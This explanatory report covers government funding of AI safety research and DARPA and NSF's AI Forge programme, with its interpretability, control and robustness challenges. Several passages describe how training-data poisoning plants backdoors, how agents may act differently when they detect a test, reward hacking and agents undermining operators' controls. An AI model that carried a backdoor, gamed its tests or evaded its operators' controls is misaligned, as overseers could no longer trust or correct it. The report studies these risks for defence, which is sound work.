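# Government-funded AI safety research and the gap between commercial scaling and security-focused work

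## Why governments pay for AI safety research

Public agencies fund AI safety research to understand advanced AI systems, keep them under human direction and protect them from attack. The United States and Britain run several such programmes, and Canada, the European Union, Singapore and China have their own. The private companies that build these systems also employ safety researchers, but the usual argument for public funding is that companies will leave some of the necessary work undone. Economists developed one version of this argument around 1960. Officials now more often use another version, based on national security, which depends on different facts.

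### The basic terms

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Their business is commercial scaling, which means using more computing power, data and engineering to build more capable models and sell access to them. Security-focused researchers instead ask whether anyone can understand these models, keep them within bounds and trust them under attack, above all in defence, intelligence and critical infrastructure such as power grids.

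US programmes divide AI safety research into three subjects. One of these, interpretability, is the study of why an AI system behaves as it does, based on its internal workings or its observed behaviour. For example, a researcher might discover that an image classifier distinguishes wolves from huskies by the snow in the background.

In official American usage, AI control means techniques that make a system reliably carry out human intent, stay within set limits and remain correctable. For example, an AI agent that orders spare parts for an air base should stay within its budget and stop when an officer tells it to. Some researchers use the term more narrowly, for precautions that would still work if the model were trying to get around them.

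Adversarial robustness is a system's ability to keep working as intended while someone deliberately attacks it. For example, a robust road-sign detector still recognises a stop sign after a vandal has put stickers on it. The House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a background paper for a congressional hearing, describes robustness as withstanding attacks "from adversaries such as China".

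Assurance is the evidence, gathered before and during use, that justifies trusting a system for a stated purpose. A navy might want trial results from the waters where it plans to use an autonomous boat, and a continuing record of the boat's errors once it is in service. The purpose matters because evidence that a chatbot is fit to draft letters does not show that it is fit to rank targets.

### Who does the work

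Officials at a funding agency write a call for proposals, choose among the teams that apply and pay the winners to do most of the research. Three American agencies come up often in this field: the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which backs high-risk technology for the military; its counterpart for the intelligence services, IARPA; and the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main civilian funder of basic science at universities.

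National laboratories are research laboratories that a government owns or sponsors. Many American ones are federally funded research and development centres, which a university, non-profit or company runs under a government contract. They have equipment that few others can match. The House Science Committee lists three of the world's fastest supercomputers at Energy Department laboratories (Frontier at Oak Ridge, Aurora at Argonne and El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore) and notes that the department also funds classified AI research.

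Government testing institutes examine frontier models and report on what they can do. Britain has the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. CAISI works with developers through voluntary agreements, so its access depends on their consent.

Universities bring researchers, students and a habit of publishing, but they usually lack access to the models they would study. In its AI policy of July 2025, which an online archive of AI laws reproduces as AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the White House acknowledges that long-term contracts for large-scale computing are far beyond most academics' budgets, and that rigorous experiments often require a model's training data and its weights (the numbers it acquires in training). Companies have the computing, data and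 weights, and need not share them. Much of the design of public programmes is aimed at getting round this problem.

### The economic argument

The economist Richard Nelson set out the classic case for government funding of basic research in his 1959 paper *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research*. A firm pays for a research project if it expects to earn back more than the project costs. But basic research tends to have unforeseen uses, often for firms in other industries, and the firm that paid for it cannot charge them all. It therefore weighs the whole cost against only part of the benefit, and turns down projects that would have been well worth their cost to society.

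Let *c* be the cost of a project, *b* what the firm earns from it and *s* what everyone else gains. The firm goes ahead if *b* > *c*, but society is better off if *b* + *s* > *c*. The firm therefore turns down projects that would benefit society when *b* < *c* < *b* + *s*. Suppose a study costs $10 million, would earn the firm $6 million and would be worth $20 million to others. The firm declines because it would lose $4 million, though society would have gained $16 million. A public grant can make that study worthwhile for the firm. If the firm would instead earn $12 million from the study, it would do it anyway, and a grant would only save its shareholders money.

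Kenneth Arrow added two difficulties in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). Research is risky, and risk-averse firms avoid risks that society as a whole could easily bear. Knowledge is also hard to sell, because buyers cannot judge what information is worth until they have seen it, and by then they no longer need to pay for it. Patents and secrecy help the seller, but they are wasteful because they keep other firms from using results that could be shared at almost no cost. Arrow concluded that a market economy will spend too little on research, especially basic research, and that the state or some other body not seeking profit should finance part of it.

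The argument applies to AI safety only under two conditions. First, the results have to be useful beyond the company that produced them. A method for reading the internals of one company's model is a shared good only if it also works on a rival's. Second, the company's own return has to fall short of the cost, and safety research varies in this respect. A developer has a commercial reason to pay for some kinds of robustness, because a bank will not buy a model that leaks its clients' data. It has less reason to pay for slow research into why neural networks generalise as they do.

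Nelson noted an exception for firms with many lines of business, which can use surprising results that a specialised firm would have to let go, and so have more reason to do basic research. A frontier developer is in a similar position because it sells one general-purpose model for thousands of uses. It may capture a larger share of the value of safety research than a chemical company of the 1950s captured from its chemistry. If so, *b* is larger and the gap is smaller than in the textbook case.

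Public funding must also increase the total amount of research. If an agency pays for studies that a developer would have done anyway, or hires away the few people able to do them, the total hardly changes. The results must also be shared. Arrow's case for state funding relies on the fact that knowledge costs little to share once it exists, and a classified project gives up much of that advantage. Such a project may still be worth funding, but it needs a different justification.

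Governments may have two other reasons to pay for AI safety research. The first is harm to outsiders. A developer whose model helps a criminal attack a hospital bears only part of the damage, so it has too little reason to prevent the attack. Economists usually recommend liability, taxes or rules for this problem before research grants, although research can make the precautions cheaper. The second is the state's own needs. An army that wants to use AI in combat has requirements that ordinary customers do not share, and it may have to pay for them as it pays for armour plate.

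### What America's AI Action Plan asks for

The US government's stated reason is of this last kind. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* opens by describing a race for global dominance in AI, and much of it is about removing regulation that hinders private companies. One of its roughly thirty headings is "Invest in AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs".

The argument is that technologists know in broad terms how large language models work, but often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. This makes the models' behaviour hard to predict, and therefore hard to use them in defence, national security or other work "where lives are at stake". On this reasoning, breakthroughs on these problems would let the United States use AI more fully in high-stakes national security work.

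In the passage, the White House argues that the government needs something it does not yet have, and does not claim that companies spend too little on such research. That need could exist even if developers were spending heavily, so the passage is weak evidence of a market failure, regardless of how later officials have used it.

Three actions follow, and the White House lists them as recommendations rather than orders:

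- DARPA should lead a technology development programme, in collaboration with CAISI and NSF, to advance interpretability, AI control systems and adversarial robustness. (DARPA and NSF now run a programme on these subjects under the name AI Forge.)
- The next National AI R&D Strategic Plan, the document that guides federal investment in AI research, should give priority to fundamental advances in the same three subjects.
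- The Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, together with CAISI, NSF and academic partners, should coordinate a hackathon initiative in which talented people from American universities test AI systems for transparency, effectiveness, use control and security vulnerabilities.

The White House AI plan's call for investment in this research includes no budget or deadline. *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, nonetheless places the call "at the heart" of the plan. That seems to overstate the importance of one heading among thirty. Directly above that heading, the White House recommends prioritizing research into new paradigms that advance AI's capabilities, so it never meant federal research money to go to safety alone.

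### From "safety" to "security"

By the time the plan appeared, the word "safety" had already left the names of both the British and the American testing institutes.

Britain moved first, when Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications: chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute gained a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the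 start.

UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* reports that one critic, Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, saw a larger change, with the government pivoting from safety towards national security. His institute studies the social effects of data and AI. The usual distinction between the words partly supports him, since "safety" in the wider sense includes misinformation and effects on society, while "security" suggests defence against an enemy or a criminal.

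Ten days later Kyle gave a fuller account in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee. Kyle (2025) wrote that other initiatives in his department, including its work on AI assurance, would deal with bias. Citing the *International AI Safety Report*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led, he told her that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, and that Britain must not ignore this. That paragraph matters more for the research discussed here than the institute's new name, because it shows that Britain had narrowed the institute's remit on social questions but still included the possibility of AI systems acting against human intentions.

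The American change came on 3 June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), whose name includes neither "safety" nor "security". In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. Yet most of the duties the statement lists concern security. CAISI was to evaluate AI capabilities that may threaten national security, look for back doors in adversaries' systems and help industry write voluntary standards. It was also to resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, a task with no British equivalent.

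Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the announcement, writing in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that the institute's core mission was continuing under a new name. Paulo Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*, called the new wording "no accident" and read it as a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness. The list of duties partly supports both readings. CAISI kept its testing role, but Lutnick's department told it to concentrate on "demonstrable" risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Kyle had asked his institute to also consider risks of unknown extent, and much research on AI control concerns failures that have not yet happened outside a laboratory.

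The American vocabulary changed again on 29 September 2026, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The legal definition is the same for now, as Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* explains, and earlier contracts and grants keep their wording. CAISI has become CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. One of the centre's first documents under the new name, written with two federal security agencies, advises developers on what to do when AI agents act without instruction and undermine their operators' controls, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Safety researchers had worried about this behaviour for years, and American officials now treat it as a security problem.

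## AI Forge: what it sets out to research

DARPA and NSF created AI Forge, with help from CAISI, to carry out the White House plan's call for research on interpretability, control and robustness. University teams compete for Project Ventures, research projects of up to a year. Each proposal must address one problem from a list that DARPA publishes, so the list determines much of what the programme will study. GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's website, says in *About AI Forge* that each university may submit only one proposal per round.

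DARPA's June 2026 report *AI Forge* lists fifteen problems, which the agency calls challenges. By October the programme had a second list, with nine problems.

### The "strategic gap"

DARPA's case for public funding is that a "strategic gap" has opened between what companies build and what the armed forces and intelligence agencies need as they start to use AI in their operations. Systems for this work must perform where lives depend on them, act faster than people can supervise, protect privacy, work with old equipment and pass strict certification. Solving these problems brings no immediate profit, so companies focus on other things and the problems remain "underfunded and under-explored".

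Matthew Marge, who manages the programme at DARPA, argued in an August 2026 talk, *Frontier AI for National Security*, that commercial AI optimises for speed and utility, that national security needs "verifiable trust under fire", and that the market "will not solve this organically" (Marge, 2026).

The third step doesn't follow from the other two. If banks and other businesses pay for enough robustness, the military can buy the result. Marge's conclusion also requires that ordinary customers do not want the same thing or will not pay enough for it. DARPA words its claim more carefully. It writes that these problems lack *immediate* payoff and are not the *primary* focus of private industry, but a company can spend a great deal on something that is not its primary focus. Neither DARPA nor Marge gives a figure for what companies spend, which a reader would need to judge whether the work is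 underfunded.

DARPA can point to a January 2026 workshop at which eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies agreed on the challenges. Their agreement is good evidence that the problems matter to the people who would use the results, but weak evidence about who would pay to solve them, because a company can agree that a problem is important while already working on it.

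Marge has another argument, which I think is stronger because it does not depend on what customers want. He plots research by scale and breadth. Companies have enormous computing power but a narrow focus, while universities study many subjects with little computing power. Marge told NSF that research needing both scale and breadth is "difficult to pursue in either environment alone".

DARPA wants to "de-risk" the problems so that companies will invest in them later, and does not expect to fund this research indefinitely. This resembles Arrow's point that firms avoid risks society could easily bear. On the programme's web page, *AI Forge*, DARPA tells companies that they will gain credibility in national security and help from talented university researchers. It also hypothesises that "pre-competitive" research, whose results rival firms can share, will speed up the adoption of AI by industry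 and federal agencies. If so, the gap exists because companies are reluctant to invest first, and public money could close it permanently, whereas a problem that only armies have would need public money for as long as they have it.

The fifteen challenges include problems of both kinds.

### Interpretability

DARPA wants what it calls operational interpretability, meaning explanations that a particular user can act on during a mission. Two of the five challenges concern finding the cause of a model's behaviour, with or without access to its internals. Two more would extend such methods to large numbers of models and to AI agents. The fifth concerns scientific results produced by AI.

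Many current methods identify features that correlate with a model's answer. DARPA asks for causal claims about what the model would have done if something inside it had been different.

Take again the classifier that tells wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Imagine that it reaches its answer from two activations, which are numbers that a network computes between input and output. Activation *s* is 1 if the photograph contains snow and 0 if it does not. Activation *m* is 1 if the animal has a long muzzle and 0 if it does not. The model computes

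score = 3*s* + 0*m* − 1.5

and converts the score into a probability of "wolf" with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−score)). Nearly every wolf in its photographs has a long muzzle and stands in snow, so both activations are high when the answer is "wolf". A correlational method would flag both. A researcher can separate them by running one photograph of a wolf in snow, changing a single activation and watching the output:

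| Change | *s* | *m* | Score | Probability of "wolf" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 82% |
| Set *m* to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 82% |
| Set *s* to 0 | 0 | 1 | −1.5 | 18% |

Only the snow activation causes the answer. The researcher can now predict that the model will call a husky in snow a wolf, and can check this with a new photograph. DARPA wants operators to have testable claims like this before they rely on a system.

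Real networks are harder to interpret because they have vast numbers of activations, and a single one is often part of several unrelated features. They also contain duplicates. Suppose a second activation also records snow, and the model uses the larger of the two. Setting *s* to 0 then leaves the answer at 82%, though the model still relies entirely on snow. So while a change in the output is evidence of a cause, an unchanged output does not rule one out. Setting an activation to 0 can also put the network into a state that never occurs in normal use, so researchers often copy in the value from another photograph instead, such as one of a wolf on grass.

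DARPA acknowledges that academic researchers have done the foundational work in this area. It wants methods that work on large models, predict how a mechanism will behave under stress, and show whether the mechanism changes while the system is running.

The armed forces often will not have a model's internals, because a company can sell access to a model without handing over its weights. DARPA therefore also wants ways to explain, from the outside, failures that appear only after a long series of steps. For example, an agent ordering spare parts might overspend at step 180 of 200 because it misread the currency on a price list at step 12, even though step 180 looks sensible on its own.

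An investigator with a full record could restart the agent from step 100, with all earlier steps unchanged, and let it finish 50 times, since the same model does not always act the same way. If 40 of the 50 runs overspend, the cause is probably in the first 100 steps, but if only 2 do, it is probably later. By halving the range each time, the investigator can narrow 200 steps down to one in about eight rounds, or 400 runs. The investigator can then test the explanation by correcting the price list and running the agent again.

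This procedure assumes a single cause. But two steps that are harmless on their own may cause a failure together, or the agent may drift so gradually that no single step caused the failure. The investigator also cannot restore the original conditions, because by then the supplier has changed its prices or the enemy has moved. DARPA asks for tools that monitor a system continuously and keep verifiable records, since investigators can replay only the steps that were recorded.

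Companies have this problem as well as armies. Any company that rents an agent from a frontier developer also lacks access to the model's internals, and will want to know who was at fault for an expensive mistake.

Both kinds of investigation take up experts' time, so DARPA wants to automate them. It warns that an automatic explanation can be fluent and false, which may be worse than none because people will trust it. Explanations must also suit their readers (an intelligence analyst and a maintenance engineer need to know different things about the same alert) and be checked continually against what the model does. DARPA also wants tools that reconstruct an agent's goals, plans, use of software tools and changes to memory. Researchers might also compile "fingerprints" of common failures, which would help an operator trace odd behaviour to a particular part of the model's training.

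The remaining challenge, an odd fit for this heading, is how people can check an AI system's scientific work once the system's knowledge exceeds theirs. A computer can verify a formal proof, but a hypothesis in biology may take years of experiments to confirm, and even then experts may disagree about the evidence. DARPA suggests combining structured expert opinion with AI judges and says researchers must also test the judges.

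### Control

The control challenges cover steerability, provenance, containment, intervention and predictive evaluation. They range from the design of an AI system to the decision to use it.

Research on steerability starts from DARPA's observation that many AI failures are failures of intent rather than ordinary software bugs. Developers may reward the wrong thing, as when an agent rewarded for closing repair tickets closes them without repairing anything. Or a model may learn a goal that works in training but fails elsewhere. A drone trained only on orange landing pads may learn to land on orange paint, and might then try to land on an orange lorry.

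DARPA wants models that recognise when they are out of their depth and ask a person. A simple calculation shows what this involves. Let *p* be the probability that the model's intended action is right, *L* the cost of a mistake and *k* the cost of stopping to ask, and assume that the person always knows the answer. The model should ask when

(1 − *p*)*L* > *k*.

If *k* is 1 and the penalty for a mistake is 10, the model should ask whenever it is less than 90% sure. If the penalty rises to 1,000, it should ask whenever it is less than 99.9% sure.

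The rule works only if the model's estimate of *p* is accurate. Suppose the model reports 99.95% confidence in cases where it is right 95% of the time. It will act without asking, and the expected loss will be 50 instead of 1. DARPA wants researchers to build reliable uncertainty estimates into the model itself, rather than add filters around it as developers often do today, and to supply tests that outsiders can use to verify those estimates.

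Provenance means a complete record of where a system's parts came from. One system may combine a company's model, other firms' tools, several datasets and frequent updates, and AI agents may have written some of the code or generated some of the data. DARPA wants officials to be able to find out exactly what is running, which parts AI wrote, what has changed since the last version and how the change affects the risk. A cryptographic signature helps by proving that a file is the one the supplier released, but it doesn't show how the file behaves. To check behaviour, DARPA proposes "diff testing", in which testers give the old and new versions the same tasks and examine every difference in what they do.

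For containment, DARPA borrows the "zero-trust" principle from computer security and assumes that the agent inside the system may be untrustworthy. This part of the programme comes closest to the narrower meaning of AI control that some researchers prefer. DARPA wants sandboxes (closed environments that limit what software can reach) with provable bounds on an agent's actions, permissions and information. For example, an agent that works with both secret and unclassified files must not carry material from one to the other.

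Having a person check every action would make many agents useless. If an agent takes 1,000 actions and a person needs 30 seconds to approve each one, approval takes more than eight hours. If only the 10 riskiest need approval, it takes five minutes. DARPA suggests sorting actions into tiers by risk, with later review and random audits for those that don't need approval. This approach depends on sorting the actions correctly, because a dangerous action in the low-risk tier goes ahead before anyone reviews it.

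An agent can still go wrong within its bounds, so DARPA also wants ways to correct it while it is running. An operator might override its instructions, withdraw its access to a tool, or use activation steering, which changes a model's internal activations to change its behaviour. Activation steering puts the wolf experiment to practical use. DARPA treats interpretability as a foundation for control because an operator who changes the wrong activation will achieve nothing or do harm. The correction must also be fast, work with partial information and leave the agent able to carry on.

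The last control challenge is predictive evaluation, or testing that credibly forecasts how an agent will perform in use. DARPA says current benchmarks don't do this, partly because they leave out the complications of real operations and partly because a capable agent can learn that it is being tested. It particularly wants estimates of rare but catastrophic failures, which ordinary testing estimates poorly.

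### How many tests a rare failure needs

Suppose a system fails in each run with probability *p*, and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Testers who have seen *n* clean runs can ask how large *p* could be before such a result became implausible, usually taken to mean a chance of less than 5%. They solve

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper bound on *p*, at 95% confidence, is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100 runs without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3%. To show that a system fails less than once in 100,000 runs, testers need about 300,000 runs without a failure, or about 474,000 runs in total if one fails.

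At ten minutes a run, 300,000 runs take 50,000 hours, or nearly six years on one machine. A thousand machines would finish in about two days, so simulation may be affordable even though sea trials are not. The bound might still not be low enough for the customer. If the armed forces used the system a million times a year, one failure in 100,000 would mean ten failures a year.

The assumptions are a bigger problem than the cost. Ten thousand small variations on each of thirty scenarios are not 300,000 independent trials, because if none of the thirty scenarios exposes a weakness, their variations will miss it too. The tests must also resemble real use. If an agent behaves differently when it recognises a test, its clean record may be weak evidence of how it behaves in real use.

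DARPA's answer is "interventional" evaluation, in which testers deliberately disturb the system to see what makes it fail. This can greatly reduce the number of test runs needed. Suppose engineers have good reason to think that a serious failure can happen only when an enemy is jamming the radio, and that jamming affects one mission in 1,000. If they test only under jamming and see no failures in 300 runs, the failure rate under jamming is at most about 1%, so the rate across all missions is at most about 1 in 100,000. Testing across all missions would take about 300,000 clean runs to establish the same bound. However, the smaller test is valid only if the engineers are right about what causes failures. The interpretability research aims to provide evidence about causes, which would help to justify that belief. DARPA accordingly describes evaluation as one part of a broader assurance case,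 alongside interpretability, monitoring and containment.

### Adversarial robustness

An attacker makes the statistics even less reliable by looking for the conditions under which a system fails and then creating them. DARPA's robustness challenges cover attacks on training data, live attacks on systems, groups of agents, systems that keep learning while in use, and the measurement of robustness.

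In data poisoning, an attacker plants malicious documents in a model's training data. The aim is often to create a back door, so that the model behaves normally until a certain trigger appears in its input. DARPA writes that a "trivially small, constant number" of manipulated files can do this.

The claim matches the main finding of Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by researchers at Anthropic, UK AISI and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker controls some percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more of it. Souly and colleagues tested this by training models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, on datasets of 6 billion to 260 billion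 tokens (words or parts of words). They added documents in which a trigger phrase came just before gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever it saw the phrase.

About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size. If a document averages 1,000 tokens, the smallest dataset holds 6 million documents and the largest 260 million, so 250 is about one in a million in the largest. Poisoning 0.1% of the documents would take 6,000 in the smallest dataset and 260,000 in the largest. The researchers also found that the number needed didn't grow with the dataset when they poisoned fine-tuning, the later stage of training in which developers adapt a model to particular tasks.

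These results support DARPA's sentence within limits. The largest model was small by the standards of frontier developers. Gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and a more complicated back door might need more documents or might not survive a developer's later training. The figure of 250 documents also doesn't measure how hard it is to get them into a company's dataset. But after these experiments, developers can no longer assume that the sheer amount of clean data protects a large model. The experiments also show that a frontier developer was studying this threat with a government institute before AI Forge began.

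DARPA considers it probably impossible to guarantee the integrity of data collected from the whole internet, so it wants models that can tolerate some bad data. It suggests, among other things, putting a verifiable limit on how far suspect data can influence a model. Researchers can already do this for small classifiers. They divide the training data into, say, 1,001 parts, train a separate model on each part and combine the models' predictions by vote. Each document goes into only one part, so 250 poisoned documents can corrupt at most 250 models. If the right answer would have won 800 votes to 201 without the attack, it still wins by at least 550 to 451. However, each model is trained on only about a thousandth of the data, so it will be much less capable. Nobody could build a frontier model that way, so DARPA also asks for new training methods and for tests that reveal a back door even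 when nobody can find the documents that caused it.

Another challenge is defending against persistent attackers. DARPA expects them to use AI systems that launch thousands of attacks a second and learn from the responses. A defence that stops 9,999 attacks in 10,000 will last about ten seconds on average against 1,000 random attempts a second, and less against an attacker who learns. DARPA wants defences that detect the probing, adapt to it and make each further attempt harder, without becoming so strict that legitimate users can't work.

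In a group of agents, a captured agent may also deceive the others. Computer scientists have studied a similar problem since around 1980. They showed that four participants who exchange unsigned messages can reach agreement despite one traitor, but three cannot. DARPA wants similar protocols that let a group of AI agents isolate a captured member and finish its task. The classic results assume that most participants stay loyal, but if all the agents are copies of one model, a trick that works on one may work on all.

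DARPA holds that the military benefits of continual learning, in which a system keeps learning from new data while in use, outweigh the risks, because periodic retraining is often too slow when conditions change quickly. One risk is that an enemy can gradually poison the system with misleading data. For example, if the vehicles a drone sees gradually turn white, winter may have come, or the enemy may be repainting its lorries to mislead the drone. The system should adapt to the change of season but resist the deception. DARPA also wants methods for removing the effects of malicious data from a model without retraining it from scratch.

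This challenge seems to me to fit the "strategic gap" best of the fifteen, since most companies can wait for a model's next scheduled version, while a unit in combat may not be able to. Even here, though, commercial and military needs are not clearly separate, because Marge lists continuous adaptation as a strength of commercial AI, which suggests that companies are exposed to the same kind of attack.

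The remaining robustness challenge is to agree on how to measure robustness. DARPA wants common descriptions of attacks, common metrics and repeatable tests, so that the officials who certify systems can compare results. By Nelson's argument, this work is one of the better candidates for public money because a shared standard benefits every buyer and every honest seller.

### The second list

DARPA and NSF had planned to revise the challenges every six months, and the second list was out within five. It has nine challenges under four headings, according to GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, with AI assurance as the new heading. The right-hand column gives the closest match by subject in the June report:

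| Second list | Closest match in the first list |
|---|---|
| **Interpretability:** Predict emerging failure | Causal interpretability |
| Establish causal accountability | Causal interpretability; late failures without access to internals; agents |
| **Control:** Enforce authorised bounds | Containment; intervention |
| Verify steerability as objectives and conditions change | Steerability |
| Control autonomous R&D and experimentation | A passage on AI scientists under containment |
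| **Robustness:** Preserve mission integrity against adaptive adversaries | Attackers who adapt |
| Sustain secure and available AI through compromise and disruption | Parts of data poisoning, groups of agents and continual learning |
| **Assurance:** Verify scientific outputs of AI systems that exceed human expertise | Scientific discovery (under interpretability) |
| Maintain defensible mission assurance over time | Predictive evaluation (under control); measurement (under robustness) |

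The assurance heading mostly regroups material from the first list. One of its two challenges, on scientific results, was previously under interpretability, where it never belonged. The other combines work on evaluation that the first list had split between control and robustness.

The words "over time" mark a change of emphasis. Much of the June report concerned evidence for a decision to deploy a system. The new assurance question is whether anyone can justify *continued* trust in a system for a particular mission as conditions change, which is a considerably harder problem. Testers who have seen 300,000 clean runs have learned about one version of a system under one set of conditions. After a software update, or a move from desert to jungle, they cannot assume the bound still holds. They also cannot run another 300,000 tests every week, so they need a way to establish how much of the old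 evidence still applies.

The question under robustness has also shifted from preventing attacks towards recovering from them, and now includes restoring secure operations after a compromise. Most of the robustness challenges in the June report were about resisting attacks, though it touched on recovery, for instance in its call for groups of agents that keep working after losing members.

Several subjects no longer have their own headings, including provenance, automated explanation, data poisoning and common benchmarks. Researchers can probably still propose work on them under the broader titles. A team that studies provenance, for example, could argue that nobody can enforce bounds on a system without knowing what is in it. But the list is revised often and a Project Venture can last twelve months, so the list may change twice and drop a team's problem before the team finishes. DARPA accepts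 this to keep up with a fast-moving field, though frequent revision suits work on agents better than basic research into how neural networks function.

The most striking addition is the control of autonomous research and development. In June this was a few lines about containing an "AI scientist" that misbehaves; now it is one of nine challenges. It fits awkwardly with the argument for the programme. In his August slides, Marge credits two commercial models released in February 2026, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, with "recursive self-improvement", meaning that AI helps to improve AI. If he is right, frontier developers face this problem before any army does, and they have their own reasons to want it solved. Public funding would then need a different justification from the one DARPA gave in June, either that competition leaves the companies too little time to solve the problem well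 or that outsiders need evidence the companies have no reason to share.

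## AI Forge: how agencies, companies and universities work together

University teams do the research in AI Forge. DARPA and NSF choose and fund the projects, frontier developers offer models and advice, and the armed forces and intelligence agencies bring problems they want solved. These groups all meet in what DARPA calls a forum, which a nonprofit manages.

### From the workshop to the first competition

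The programme took shape when eight frontier AI companies met defence and intelligence officials at the January 2026 workshop. NSF and NIST also took part, according to Marge. DARPA has not named the companies in its accounts of the workshop. Neither DARPA nor Marge mentions any university among the participants, although universities were to do the work.

On 1 June, DARPA's request for information, *AI Forge Program* (2026), asked universities what they could contribute. They had three weeks to respond, in no more than eight pages. Each university could send only one response, approved by its vice president for research or someone of similar rank, so research offices first had to canvass university staff. CU Boulder's *NSF-DARPA Request for Information*, for example, asks people on campus about their expertise, equipment and past work.

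Several of DARPA's questions were about speed. It asked whether universities had ever signed a government subcontract within 30 days of being chosen, and if not, which terms usually delayed signing. It also told universities not to respond if they were unwilling to share intellectual property, and warned them that representatives of frontier AI companies might read their answers.

DARPA says the nearly 130 responses validate "the urgent, nationwide demand" for a programme of this kind. They certainly show that universities want the money. But writing eight pages is little work for a chance at a grant of a million dollars or more, and universities would probably have responded in similar numbers even if companies were already funding this research generously.

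DARPA had said a nonprofit would run the forum, and the job went to Riverside Research, which does research for defence and intelligence agencies. GovSignals explains that Riverside publishes each call for proposals, passes the submissions to the government and negotiates a subcontract with each winner. The first competition, Cycle 1, had closed by late August, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum*. At the time, the programme's website showed 129 participating institutions and no active Project Ventures.

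As of late November, DARPA and NSF did not appear to have announced any Cycle 1 winners, though they had issued the second list of challenges. GovSignals promised a new schedule for 23 October. A month after that date, the home page still seems to have described the schedule as forthcoming, so either the second call is late or nobody has updated the page.

There is now a public figure for the programme's size, $40 million. On 8 October the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, announced a broad research agreement with NSF. The release, reprinted as The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*, names AI Forge among the first areas of joint interest and lists "$40 million" beside it. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Plans Research Talent Exchange With DOE’s Genesis Mission* also calls AI Forge a $40 million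 initiative. Neither specifies which agency will pay, over how many years, or whether the sum includes computing. At the first cycle's limit of $1.5 million per project, $40 million would pay for 26 projects and leave only $1 million for management.

That is small next to the $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing that eleven technology companies pledged on the same day to the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department effort to use AI in science, as MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission* reports. OpenAI pledged $200 million, and Anthropic and Google $150 million each. These are contributions in kind, and companies may value their own computing generously. Still, frontier developers can evidently supply researchers on a large scale when they want to. Nobody has published a comparable figure for AI Forge.

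### Who decides and who supplies what

A Governing Council, with DARPA as lead and NSF as co-lead, manages the forum, provides its base funding and approves every project. Frontier AI companies sit on the forum's scientific advisory board, and a national security advisory board represents the agencies that might use the results.

The table shows what each group gives and gets. Parts of it, especially who provides the computing, are inferred from a chart in Marge's August talk.

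| Group | Gives | Gets |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA and NSF | Base funding, management, final choice of projects | Progress on the challenges |
| Frontier AI companies | Model credits, computing, advice on challenges and projects, staff to liaise with teams | Shared intellectual property, early software, contact with possible recruits, help with facility clearances |
| Defence and intelligence agencies | Problems, use cases, operationally relevant data | Demonstrations, prototypes, technology to adopt |
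| Universities | Research teams | Funding, models, computing, data |

Model credits are prepaid use of a company's model. They let a team query the model and record its answers, but they don't normally include the weights. GovSignals says the first cycle supports cloud access, not models that universities host themselves. Cloud access is enough to study an agent's failures from the outside. To change activations inside a network, as in the wolf experiment, a team would need a special arrangement with the developer, or would have to rent cloud computers and run a model with public weights. So AI Forge may ease universities' shortage of computing sooner than it gives them access to the internals of the most capable models.

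Data are another difficulty, because all work in the programme must qualify as fundamental research, which broadly means research whose results a university is free to publish, and records of real military operations are often classified. Agencies will therefore have to find data that are harmless enough to release but realistic enough to be useful, or build simulations. A facility clearance allows an organisation to handle classified material, but it would not make a classified dataset publishable. In Marge's chart, companies seem to gain this clearance by taking part, with DARPA's help, and it would be valuable to a company that wants more defence business.

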